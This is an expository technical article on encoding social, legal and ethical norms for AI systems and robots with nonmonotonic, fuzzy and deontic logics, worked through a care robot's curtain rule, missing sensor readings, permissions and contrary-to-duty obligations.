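# Fuzzy and Nonmonotonic Logics for Implementing Norms in AI Systems

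## Why plain if-then rules fail on exceptions and vague terms

Nonmonotonic and fuzzy logics are formal logics that researchers use to write norms in a form a machine can apply. A norm is a rule about what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do, whether it comes from law, ethics, custom or company policy. Most norms have exceptions, and many depend on words without a sharp boundary, such as "distressed" or "reasonable". Nonmonotonic logics handle exceptions by letting a system withdraw an earlier conclusion when it receives a new fact or rule. Fuzzy logic handles vague words by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

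A short rule for a care robot shows why ordinary logic has trouble with both. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, worked it out for a robot that helps people get dressed and can also operate the curtains:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains that it cannot open them while the user is undressed,
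- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them.

Rules with this structure are called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend and colleagues built this one in steps. The first line serves the user's autonomy. Open curtains expose an undressed user, so they added an exception for privacy. But a refusal might upset the user badly, which they judged worse than the loss of privacy, so they added an exception to the exception.

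*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an assistive robot that needs the same layering. One of its nine SLEEC rules has three nested exceptions. If the user does too few repetitions of an exercise, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks through a screen how they are. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session.

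### The curtain rule in classical logic

Classical logic is the two-valued logic of the textbooks. To use it, an engineer first gives a letter to each atom, that is, to each basic statement the rule tests or concludes. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use *a* for "the user asks the robot to open the curtains", *d* for "the user is dressed", *h* for "the user is highly distressed" and *o* for "the robot ought to open the curtains". A naive encoding then turns each line of the rule into its own formula, with → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

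1. a → o
2. a ∧ ¬d → ¬o
3. a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

If the user asks for open curtains while undressed, formula 1 yields *o* and formula 2 yields ¬*o*. Classical logic permits any conclusion from a contradiction, so the robot could also derive a duty to switch off the heating. The formulas are a problem even before anyone makes a request. They can both be true only if *a* and ¬*d* never occur together, so two norms about curtains entail the false factual claim that everyone who asks for open curtains is dressed.

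Writing the second line with ¬*o* causes part of the trouble. An obligation means that someone ought to do something, a prohibition that they ought not to, and a permission that they may. The formula ¬*o* means only that the robot has no duty to open the curtains, so it may still open them. Troquard and colleagues therefore represent the prohibition with a separate letter, *n*, for the duty not to open them. They also distinguish duties from acts, so if *o* is true but a jammed motor keeps the curtains shut, the norm is breached without a contradiction.

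Putting *n* into formula 2 removes the formal contradiction, but the robot now has a duty to open the curtains and a duty to leave them closed, and the formulas don't determine which one it should follow. If the engineer adds the sensible principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(o ∧ n), the contradiction returns.

Behind this is a property of classical logic called monotonicity. As McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), states it, if a sentence *q* follows from a collection *A* of sentences, and every sentence of *A* is also in *B*, then *q* follows from *B*:

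if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q.

A proof of *q* from *A* uses only sentences in *A*, and *B* contains all of those sentences, so the same proof still works in *B*. Once *o* follows from formula 1 and a request, adding a fact about clothing or another rule about privacy cannot remove it. An exception written as an extra rule can only add a second conclusion to the first.

### Why a list of exceptions does not finish the job

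The obvious repair is to write each exception into the conditions of the rule it limits. Troquard and colleagues do this for the curtains, with *s* for the duty to tell the user why the curtains stay closed:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

At most one of the three parts applies in any situation, so the duties cannot conflict. The formula also yields no spurious duties. For example, when an undressed, calm user asks, *n* and *s* follow but *o* does not. Troquard and colleagues conclude that classical logic is enough for rules that people have elicited by Townsend's method. This seems right when the rule is finished and the sensor readings are complete, but difficulties arise when the rule is unfinished or readings are missing.

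Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception that they left out of the finished rule. At night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone. To add this exception, the engineer has to insert "and the lights are on" into the middle part of the formula and write a fourth part for the dark room. Every new exception requires editing formulas that somebody has already written and checked.

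The list also has no end, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. A rowboat will take you across a river provided that it has oars and rowlocks, that these are unbroken, and that they fit each other, but someone can always add another condition, such as that no sea monster swallows the boat. The standard example in the field is the rule that birds fly. *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a draft by McCarthy, reports Marvin Minsky's list of exceptions to it: ostriches, penguins, dead birds, birds with casts on their wings, and others that nobody has yet proposed and so cannot be written down in advance.

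Townsend and colleagues accept the same limit for norms. Following the philosopher John Horty, they doubt that anyone could state a fully qualified rule, let alone learn it or reason with it. They propose to stop adding exceptions when another round would not increase confidence in the rule. This is a practical stopping point, but it does not guarantee that the rule covers every exception. The engineers of the exercise robot instead kept severe physical problems out of its SLEEC rules and left them to its main control logic.

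If-then rules fail in a different way when facts are missing. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), Reiter considers the rule that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. A classical reasoner that knows only that Tweety is a bird must prove that Tweety is none of these exceptions before it can apply the rule. It has no facts to prove this, so it never concludes that Tweety flies, and the rule fails for the ordinary birds it was meant to cover.

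The curtain formula has the same weakness. Its atoms depend on what the robot can detect. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a care robot needs a camera and suitable software before a norm about users who have fallen can have any effect. If the camera isn't working and the robot knows only that the user has asked, the formula implies that *o* or *n* holds but not which one, so the robot can't use it to choose an action.

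Troquard and colleagues' implementation avoids this, but by leaving classical logic. Their logic program uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if it cannot be derived, so the program treats the user as undressed without a fact establishing that she is dressed. Given only a request, it concludes that the robot must not open the curtains. If the fact that the user is dressed is added, the program no longer draws that conclusion. The program is therefore nonmonotonic, even though the translation on paper is classical. This somewhat weakens the case that classical logic is all a working robot needs.

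A logic for the curtain rule must handle exceptions, revision and degrees of applicability, which are easily confused. Exceptions require one rule to give way to another, even when all the facts are known from the start. Revision is needed when new facts arrive later. If the robot refuses to open the curtains for an undressed user and the refusal upsets her badly, this new fact must cancel the prohibition and restore the duty to open them. (The classical formula can follow her change of mood only if some other program first deletes the old fact ¬*h*.) Degrees of applicability are needed because the rule's conditions are vague, and no exception or later observation will determine how upset a person must be to count as "highly distressed".

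### Vagueness, uncertainty and open texture

A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use the word "dressed" as an example. A user scores types of clothing by how dressed each makes her: 1 for a dress, 0.8 for a nightgown or robe, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a shirt, and 0.1 for socks or a hat. She sets 0.8 as the acceptable level when the curtains are open.

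These numbers measure how far a garment makes someone dressed, not how likely she is to be wearing it. Assadi and Inverardi point out that in winter a person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, yet the sundress makes her fully dressed and the socks hardly at all. Probability describes uncertainty about facts, such as whether the user has a robe on when the room is too dim for the robot to tell. A better camera would resolve that uncertainty, but even a perfect view of someone wearing only a shirt would leave open whether she is dressed.

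The distinction matters in practice because both quantities are numbers between 0 and 1 and can be confused. When an image classifier returns 0.7 for "dressed", that number is normally its confidence that the user is dressed. If a fuzzy rule uses it as a degree of dress, the system will treat a fully clothed user in poor light as partly dressed and may keep the curtains shut unnecessarily.

Open texture is a different problem. It is the openness of a legal term to cases that its drafters did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If a child drives an electric toy car into the park, the facts are clear, and measuring the car more carefully would not settle whether the ban applies. Someone with authority has to decide what the ban should cover, and that decision partly makes the rule.

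Assadi and Inverardi hold that two-valued logic cannot capture human reasoning in ethically sensitive situations. Their clothing example supports a narrower claim, because it gives a reason only to grade the evidence behind an atom. The clothing scores are graded, but the threshold converts them to "dressed" or "undressed" before the robot decides anything. The example does not settle whether the norm itself should hold to a degree.

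### Where the two logics come from and what they supply

Fuzzy logic goes back to Lotfi Zadeh's paper *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), which introduced sets that things can belong to by degrees. A membership function assigns the degree, for example by mapping a heart rate to a degree of distress.

The systematic study of nonmonotonic reasoning is some fifteen years younger. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a survey of the field, dates it to about 1980 and credits McCarthy's influence. Three proposals from that time set the direction:

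- Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His journal article of the same title followed in 1980.
- McCarthy's circumscription lets a program conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing it knows implies a missing oar, it takes the boat to be usable.
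- McDermott and Doyle, in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, defined the whole class as logics in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems, and worked out a proof procedure for one of them.

In an early large test of if-then rules in law, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London rewrote a large part of the 1981 Act as rules in the style of the programming language Prolog. Much of the Act suits this treatment. For example, one provision is almost an if-then rule as written: a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there.

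Other provisions of the Act raise both difficulties from the curtain example. If someone finds a newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom, the law presumes "unless the contrary is shown" that the child was born there to a qualifying parent. A program must withdraw that conclusion if the parents turn up and are neither citizens nor settled, which requires nonmonotonic reasoning. The Act also requires an applicant for naturalisation to be "of good character". A program can include those words as a condition, but it cannot decide on its own who meets it.

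In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue for nonmonotonic logics because they see ethical rules as default rules, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions. Default rules and the related defeasible rules let an engineer state the ordinary case once and add exceptions later. Advocates of fuzzy logic offer it as a way to translate measurements into vague terms and to combine several such terms in one decision.

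Nonmonotonic logic, which handles exceptions, and fuzzy logic, which handles vague terms, do not seem able to replace each other. McCarthy argued that probabilities do not remove the need for nonmonotonic reasoning, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have listed the unusual possibilities, such as a bridge or a sea monster in a river-crossing puzzle, to which they might assign probabilities. He thought the same seemed true of fuzzy logic. Conversely, a rule about distressed users that allows for exceptions still needs somebody to say what counts as distress.

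Deontic logic formalizes obligation, prohibition and permission, and engineers can combine it with either fuzzy or nonmonotonic logic. Dyoub and colleagues find deontic logic well suited to ethical systems based on laws, but poorly suited to those that judge an act by its consequences.

None of these logics supplies the content of the norms. Dyoub and colleagues noted in 2020 that there was no complete, widely accepted model of moral judgement to encode. In the curtain example, the user chose the clothing scores and the threshold of 0.8, and Townsend and colleagues leave stakeholders to negotiate whether distress should outweigh privacy. A care home that put privacy first could delete the last line of the rule, and the shorter version would be just as consistent and run just as well.

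## Writing a rule whose conclusion an exception can withdraw

Townsend and colleagues modelled the "unless" clauses of the curtain rule on defeasible reasoning, in which the conclusion for the ordinary case holds until a specific reason defeats it. An engineer can keep that structure in code with default logic, answer set programming or defeasible logic. In all three, the duty to open the curtains should follow from the request alone, lapse when the robot learns that the user is undressed, and return when it learns that she is highly distressed.

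The letters mean the same as in the classical encoding: *a* (asked), *d* (dressed), *h* (highly distressed), and the duties *o* (open), *n* (do not open) and *s* (say why).

### Default logic

A default rule in Reiter's logic has the form

α : β / γ

The prerequisite α has to follow from what the reasoner already accepts. The justification β only has to be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up accepting. If both tests succeed, the reasoner adds the consequent γ. The curtain rule becomes three defaults:

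- D1: a : d / o
- D2: a ∧ ¬d : ¬h / n ∧ s
- D3: a ∧ ¬d ∧ h : o / o

D1 means that if the user has asked, and nothing the robot accepts implies that she is undressed, the robot ought to open the curtains. D3 has no exception yet, so its justification repeats its consequent. A separate set *W* contains the known facts and the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(o ∧ n).

Reiter called a finished set of conclusions an extension. There is an apparent circle in the idea, because a justification has to be consistent with the finished set, and the set isn't finished until the defaults have done their work. The way out is to guess the set and check the guess:

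1. Guess a set *E*.
2. Start again from *W* and everything that follows from it classically.
3. Add the consequent of each default whose prerequisite is already in the new set and whose justification is consistent with *E*. Draw the classical consequences, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. If the new set is exactly *E*, then *E* is an extension.

Now the facts can arrive one at a time.

- The user asks. *W* contains *a*. Nothing contradicts *d*, so D1 adds *o*. The other two defaults lack their prerequisites. The robot ought to open the curtains.
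- The user is undressed. *W* now contains ¬d, which contradicts the justification of D1. D2 applies and adds *n* and *s*, so the robot ought to leave the curtains closed and explain.
- The user is highly distressed. *W* now contains *h*, which contradicts the justification of D2. D3 applies, and the duty to open returns.

Each situation has exactly one extension. Suppose someone guesses that the robot ought to open the curtains in the second situation. The check rejects this guess because D1 cannot supply *o* and D2 supplies *n*, so the rebuilt set differs from the guess.

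### Answer set programming

Answer set programming applies a similar idea to logic programs. Dyoub and colleagues give the general form of a rule as

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

The conclusion H holds if the first group of conditions is true and the second group "can be safely assumed to be false". The word *not* is negation as failure. With *u* for "the user is undressed", and `:-` for the arrow, the curtain rule takes four lines:

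```
o :- a, not u.
n :- a, u, not h.
s :- a, u, not h.
o :- a, u, h.
```

To test whether a set of atoms is an answer set, we delete every rule that contains "not x" for some x in the set, then remove the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is an answer set if the atoms we can derive from the resulting rules are exactly the atoms in the set.

For an undressed user who asks, the right guess is {a, u, n, s}. Because it contains *u*, we delete the first rule. We remove "not h" from the second and third rules, which then yield *n* and *s*. The fourth rule never applies because *h* is absent. With the request alone, the answer set is {a, o}, and with all three facts it is {a, u, h, o}.

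Troquard and colleagues ran a similar program, with *d* in place of *u*, in the solver clingo. For an undressed and highly distressed user, clingo returned a single answer set containing the duty to open the curtains. They also ran the rule in Prolog, with commands that print a sentence for each duty, such as "I have the obligation not to open curtains". Both programs include the fact that "someoneelse" is dressed, only because every predicate has to appear in some conclusion or fact and the user in the example is not dressed.

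A program may also have no answer set. The exercise robot of *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* encourages a user who does too few repetitions, unless it has already encouraged her. A hasty engineer might write that as

```
encourage :- few_repetitions, not encouraged.
encouraged :- encourage.
```

A guess that includes "encouraged" deletes the only rule that could derive it, while a guess that omits it keeps that rule, which then derives it. Every guess therefore fails, and the solver returns nothing, even though a nurse would understand the rule. The word "already" refers to an earlier moment, which the program needs time stamps to express. The exercise robot's engineers instead used abstract state machines, in which an update takes effect in the next state, so the loop does not arise.

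### Defeasible logic and its proof procedure

Defeasible logic leaves the exceptions out of the ordinary rule altogether. A separate list, the superiority relation, settles which rule wins. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, write a rule as a label, a list of premises, a double arrow and a conclusion. Their version adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. For the curtains it is enough to declare *o* and *n* opposites:

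- r1: a ⇒ o
- r2: a, ¬d ⇒ n
- r3: a, ¬d, h ⇒ o
- r4: n ⇒ s
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

To prove a conclusion, the reasoner builds a case for it and answers every objection:

1. Find an applicable rule for the conclusion, meaning one whose premises all hold.
2. List all the rules for the opposite conclusion.
3. Discard each listed rule that has a premise the reasoner cannot prove.
4. Defeat each of the others with an applicable rule that is superior to it and supports the conclusion.

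If any rule for the opposite survives steps 3 and 4, the proof fails.

Suppose the robot knows only that the user has asked. Rule r1 is applicable, and only r2 supports the opposite conclusion. The robot has no proof that the user is undressed, so it discards r2 and concludes *o*.

When the facts also include that she is undressed, the same proof fails. Rule r2 now applies. The only rule that could defeat it is r3, which the robot discards because it cannot prove the distress that r3 requires. Rule r2 defeats r1, the only other rule against *n*, so the proof of *n* from r2 succeeds. Rule r4 then adds the duty to explain.

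Once the robot learns that the user is highly distressed, r3 applies and defeats r2, so *o* follows again. The argument for *o* can start from r1, even though r1 is weaker than r2, because the rule that defeats r2 can be any applicable rule for *o*.

Rule r4 makes the explanation, *s*, depend on *n*, so that when r3 defeats the prohibition, the explanation is withdrawn too. If the explanation had its own rule, a, ¬d ⇒ s, with the same premises as the prohibition, r3 would defeat only the prohibition when the user became distressed. Nothing would oppose *s*, and the robot would open the curtains while telling the user that it could not.

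People used to classical logic tend to write the exceptions into the premises anyway, and so do language models. Horner and colleagues tested models on an Australian telecommunications code that limits when a supplier may close a customer's complaint. One generated rule forbade closing the complaint if the customer had not consented and the supplier had not complied with any of three clauses. The researchers marked the premises as wrong because the existence of a complaint was enough for the prohibition to apply. Separate rules already permitted closing the complaint in the four exceptional cases.

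### When the rules support two answers

The encodings so far all rank distress above privacy and privacy above the user's request. Suppose the people responsible for the robot have not agreed on a ranking. An engineer might then write the request and the concern for privacy as two independent defaults:

- a : o / o
- ¬d : n / n

If an undressed user asks for open curtains, this theory has two extensions. Applying the first default adds *o*, which makes *n* inconsistent and blocks the second. Applying the second default first blocks the first. The corresponding logic program has two answer sets:

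```
o :- a, not n.
n :- u, not o.
```

The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

A credulous reasoner accepts a conclusion if at least one extension contains it. A sceptical reasoner accepts it only if every extension does. (Users of answer set programming often call these brave and cautious reasoning.)

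A machine that reasons credulously and acts on one extension always has an instruction to follow, but the choice of extension may be arbitrary. By default, clingo stops at the first answer set it finds, so a robot that used its output directly might open the curtains or keep them closed depending on the search order. After a software update, the same request from the same user could get a different answer, and the robot could not give her a reason for the change.

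The sceptical robot concludes neither that it ought to open the curtains nor that it ought not to. Without an instruction, it will probably leave them closed. The effect is the same as ranking privacy first, although nobody chose that ranking. This is tolerable for curtains, but a moving car with no new instruction may carry on at the same speed.

Scepticism is built into defeasible logic. If the engineer deletes r2 > r1, each rule blocks the other and neither duty follows. Defeasible logic is also slightly more cautious than sceptical reasoning over extensions. Suppose the robot must acknowledge the request if it ought to open the curtains, and also if it ought not to. Every extension then contains the duty to acknowledge, so sceptical reasoning over extensions accepts it. Defeasible logic does not, because each rule applies only when its condition has been proved, and neither *o* nor *n*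 can be proved.

Both kinds of reasoning seem useful at different times. Before the robot goes into service, a credulous query is an easy way to find conflicts. If it returns both *o* and *n* for the same facts, somebody has to choose between them. In service, sceptical reasoning is safer, provided the designers have chosen what the robot does when no duty follows, such as asking the user to put on a robe.

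### What "unless" means

These encodings are all based on the assumption that "unless" introduces something that defeats a rule, but researchers disagree about this. How the word is interpreted affects what a robot does, because the SLEEC format uses it in every exception.

Troquard and colleagues, whose translation appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024, argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" means that the robot opens them if she is dressed, and only suggests that it does not if she is undressed. If "unless" were an exclusive "or", both would be part of the meaning. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which suggests that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. By a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, a suggestion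 that can be cancelled like this is not part of what the sentence means. The last line of the curtain rule cancels the suggestion about undressed users in the same way, since it has the robot open the curtains for some of them.

Troquard and colleagues therefore follow W. V. O. Quine, who read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". In classical logic this is equivalent to the inclusive "or", φ ∨ ψ. Cook (2020) calls this the standard translation taught to students. He argues that it is wrong for intuitionists, whose logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so the right translation depends partly on the logic one has already chosen.

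The inclusive "or" has an awkward property, which is that its two sides can change places. "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" becomes equivalent to "she is undressed unless the robot ought to open the curtains". The SLEEC format limits the damage, because a full exception also has an "in which case" part. Troquard and colleagues translate "φ unless ψ in which case χ" as

(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

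and here the order does matter.

The alternative is to treat an "unless" clause as a defeater, which is what the tool paper *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) calls such clauses in the SLEEC rule language. Townsend and colleagues distinguish a defeater that supplies a contrary reason from a stronger kind that undermines the link between a reason and its conclusion. The superiority relation suits the first kind, as when r2 defeats r1, and the justification of a default suits the second. For example, if the user is undressed, D1 stops supporting *o* without supporting any other conclusion.

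When the robot has all the relevant facts, Quine's reading and the defeater reading agree on whether it should open the curtains. They differ when the robot does not know whether the user is dressed. On Quine's reading, it has a duty to open the curtains only if it can prove that she is dressed, while on the defeater reading the duty stands until it learns that she is undressed. Townsend and colleagues seem to have had defeaters in mind, since they wanted rules that new evidence could overturn.

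Assadi and Inverardi object to any use of "unless" as a logical connective, arguing that it introduces inconsistencies because p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). The two formulas do differ, and an engineer could easily confuse them. Let *p* be the duty to open the curtains, *q* "the user is undressed" and *r* "a visitor is standing outside". Under the first formula, either exception lifts the duty. An engineer who writes two separate sentences, "open unless she is undressed" and "open unless a visitor is outside", gets the second formula, which lifts the duty only when both exceptions hold. The system must then open the curtains on an undressed user whenever nobody is outside.

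This shows that a string of "unless" clauses is ambiguous, not that the connective is inconsistent. The compiled formula of Troquard and colleagues avoids the ambiguity by fixing the brackets so that each exception sits inside the previous one. The second exception then counts only if the first also holds.

Troquard and colleagues mention a different bracketing in a footnote, under which a later exception counts on its own. Both bracketings give the same result for the curtains, because a dressed and distressed user gets open curtains either way. They can give different results for the exercise robot, which follows the nested reading. Its default is to show the next exercise after a minute's rest, and its clause about physical problems comes last. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses this order to avoid interrupting users who merely lack motivation.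 But if a user completes every repetition and hurts herself in the process, the first exception doesn't apply, so the clause about physical problems has no effect. The rule then has the robot show her the next exercise, unless the injury is bad enough for the main control logic to step in.

### How flattening can lose "when asked"

Assadi and Inverardi propose replacing "unless" with a chain of if-then-else statements. For the curtains they write: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, do not open them; else, open them. Any programming language can express such a chain, which always gives exactly one answer.

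It has also lost the condition that the user asked for the curtains to be opened. Their algorithm for the robot has the same gap. It works out whether the user is dressed, computes a distress score between 0 and 1, and opens the curtains if she is dressed or the score is above 0.6. If the robot ran this continuously, it would open the curtains on an undressed, distressed woman who had asked for nothing and who might be upset because she fears being seen.

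Assadi and Inverardi's description of the case study does begin with the robot being asked, so they presumably intend another component to call the algorithm only after a request. The request is then not part of the rule, and anyone who checks only the rule will not notice if that component fails to test for a request.

Their general scheme has a more serious problem. It turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". In the SLEEC format, c₀ is the trigger, which here is the user's request to open the curtains. Read literally, the scheme makes the machine check the exceptions only when the trigger is false. If an undressed user asked, the machine would open the curtains at once, because the first condition is true and it would check no further. The curtain version avoids this only because it uses "the user is dressed" as the first condition instead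 of the request.

A nested version keeps the request on the outside:

```
if the user has asked:
    if she is dressed: open the curtains
    else if she is not highly distressed: keep them closed and explain
    else: open the curtains
```

The compiled formula of Troquard and colleagues does the same by repeating *a* in each of its three parts. This makes the formula longer, but anyone who copies one part into another program also copies the request.

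### Changing the rule and losing a sensor

All the correct encodings agree when the facts are complete, so the choice between them depends more on what happens when somebody changes the rule or a reading is missing. For example, Townsend and colleagues left out an exception for a dark room at night (*k*). In defeasible logic, the engineer can add it with a new rule, r5: a, ¬d, k ⇒ o, and a priority, r5 > r2, without changing the existing rules.

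In default logic the engineer has to add a new default and also edit D2, so that its justifications include ¬k. The logic program needs similar edits, unless its author has planned ahead and gathered the exceptions under one atom:

```
n :- a, u, not exception.
s :- a, u, not exception.
o :- a, u, exception.
exception :- h.
```

The dark room then takes one more line, `exception :- k.`

The three formalisms give different results if an engineer adds the new rule but forgets the rest of the change. In defeasible logic, r2 and r5 block each other in a dark room, and the robot has no duty either way. In default logic, the unedited D2 still applies and the new default cannot, so the curtains stay closed as if nobody had added an exception. The original four-line logic program yields both *o* and *n*. If it also contains a constraint, which is a rule with no conclusion that forbids its conditions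 from holding together, it has no answer set. This complete failure is the easiest to spot in testing, but probably the worst to have while the robot is working.

Default logic is closest to the idea of an assumption that holds until something contradicts it, and Catala, a programming language for statutes, builds on a form of default logic. Defeasible logic states the priorities explicitly, so a lawyer or a care manager can dispute r3 > r2 without reading the rest of the rules. Its proofs also serve as explanations because they record which objections the system checked and how it resolved them.

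Logic programming has mature, freely available software, and its rules can refer to several people and things at once. Troquard and colleagues show this with a queue at a public office. Ana holds number 3 and has agreed to let blind people go first. Luc, who is blind, holds number 5 and accepts priority. At turn 3, their Prolog program calls Luc and thanks Ana. Without the fact that Luc accepts priority, it calls Ana. Reasoning can still take a lot of computation in the worst case, and Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard describe general reasoning with SLEEC rules as computationally intractable.

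Missing readings can cause errors in all three formalisms. If the distress sensor fails while an undressed user is asking for open curtains, nothing contradicts ¬h, so D2 applies; "not h" evaluates to true in the program; and the defeasible procedure discards r3. In each case the robot refuses because it treats a missing reading the same way as a reading that the user is calm.

When the system has no reading of the user's clothes, its behavior depends on whether the engineer used the atom *u* (undressed) or *d* (dressed). The program with *u* opens the curtains when the camera is off, because it cannot derive that the user is undressed. The version by Troquard and colleagues uses *d*, so it treats her as undressed and keeps them closed, which is safer for privacy. The two programs look so similar that a reviewer could easily overlook the difference.

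Answer set programming offers a remedy, because it allows classical negation alongside negation as failure. Writing `-d` for "the robot has established that she is undressed", an engineer can separate three cases:

```
o :- a, d.
n :- a, -d, not h.
o :- a, -d, h.
check :- a, not d, not -d.
```

The last line has the robot check with the user when it has no evidence either way. The distress reading needs a similar rule, because `not h` still holds both when the user is calm and when the sensor is broken.

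Omitting such a line can have much more serious consequences than a mistake about curtains. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* includes a rule under which an assistive robot called ALMI does not call emergency support if the user does not assent. If an engineer encoded "does not assent" with negation as failure, an unconscious user who could not answer would count as having refused help, unless another rule covered her case.

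## Handling duties that conflict or have already been broken

The curtain rules treated the duties *o* and *n* as plain atoms declared to be opposites. This works for one robot and one act, but a larger rule base needs a general way to mark a conclusion as a duty. It also has to handle permissions, conflicting duties and duties that have already been broken.

Defeasible deontic logic adds three operators to defeasible rules: [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. "The robot ought to open the curtains if asked" becomes a ⇒ [O] open, and [F] open means the same as [O] ¬open. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, set out how the operators interact:

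- A duty that one rule yields can serve as a premise of another rule.
- As with the jammed curtains, a broken duty is not a contradiction, so [O] pay and ¬pay can both hold.
- [O] pay conflicts with [O] ¬pay and with [P] ¬pay. Two permissions, [P] pay and [P] ¬pay, do not conflict.

Choosing the wrong operator can turn a permission into a duty. Suppose a norm bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If an engineer encodes the sign as [O] U-turn and ranks it above the ban, a self-driving car must make a U-turn at every such sign. Horner and colleagues saw a language model make this mistake with an early version of their prompt, when it encoded a supplier's permission to close a complaint once the customer consents as a duty to close it.

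### Two kinds of permission

An act is weakly permitted if the reasoner cannot derive a prohibition on it, and strongly permitted if a rule permits it. Suppose a home robot must not tell visitors about the user's medicines but may tell her nurse. Her brother visits and asks what she has been eating. No norm mentions food, so the robot may answer him if it needs only weak permission, but not if it needs strong permission.

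Some systems build this choice in as a default. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, suggest setting the default by the type of act. They would let a machine walk or sit unless someone forbids it, but share personal information only if someone allows it.

Weak and strong permission also differ when norms conflict. Governatori and colleagues consider one rule that forbids vehicles to enter a park and another that requires entry in an emergency, with no ranking between them. Defeasible logic then derives neither duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. These permissions exist only because the rules are unranked, and nobody has decided that either action is acceptable. An automated ambulance that needed strong permission would not have it for either action.

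A strong permission can also block a prohibition that somebody adds later, whereas a weak permission disappears as soon as an applicable prohibition arrives.

A strong permission can be written either as a rule with [P] in its conclusion or as a defeater, which in defeasible logic is a rule that can block a conclusion but never support one. For example, if a norm bans private cars on polluted weekends, a defeater for emergencies blocks the ban without creating a duty to drive. Governatori and colleagues find little difference between the two, except that they let only a [P] rule list several permissions in order of preference. If the reasoner can derive a prohibition on the first, it moves to the second.

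They illustrate these lists with the US Copyright Act, which lets an owner recover either actual damages or statutory damages. The example seems to fit poorly, because the owner may choose statutory damages even when nothing prohibits recovering actual damages. The list would suit a robot that may tell a patient's daughter about a fall or, if the patient has forbidden that, tell the patient's nurse.

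### When somebody has already broken a duty

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because somebody has broken another one. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that shows how hard such duties are to formalize. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give an office version, to which the fourth sentence below adds the breach:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
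2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.
4. She does not review it.

The four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good formalization should preserve both features.

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, for "it ought to be that", to classical logic. It has three principles that matter here. If O(p → q) and Op, then Oq. Whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. And no act is both obligatory and forbidden. With *p* for "she reviews the budget" and *q* for "she submits it", a natural translation is:

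1. Op
2. O(p → q)
3. ¬p → O¬q
4. ¬p

Lines 1 and 2 yield Oq, and lines 3 and 4 yield O¬q. So the manager both ought to submit the budget and ought not to submit it, which the third principle rules out.

Moving the operator removes the contradiction but creates other problems. If line 2 becomes p → Oq, it follows from line 4 alone, because a classical conditional with a false "if" part is always true. Line 4 would also imply that if the manager reviews the budget, she ought to burn it. If line 3 becomes O(¬p → ¬q), it follows from line 1. The logic then no longer yields O¬q, but lines 1 and 2 still yield Oq, so the manager ought to submit a budget she has not reviewed.

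In defeasible deontic logic the norms become three rules:

- r1: ⇒ [O] review
- r2: review ⇒ [O] submit
- r3: ¬review ⇒ [O] ¬submit

Given the fact ¬review, r1 yields the duty to review, which she has violated. Rule r2 does not apply, because its premise is that she reviews the budget, and a duty to review it does not make that true. Rule r3 yields the duty not to submit. The conflict returns if an engineer writes [O] review as the premise of r2, because r2 and r3 then both apply.

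Many norms state a fallback for their own violation. The compensation operator, ⊗, puts a duty and its fallbacks into one rule. Governatori and colleagues give this example:

invoice ⇒ [O] pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest

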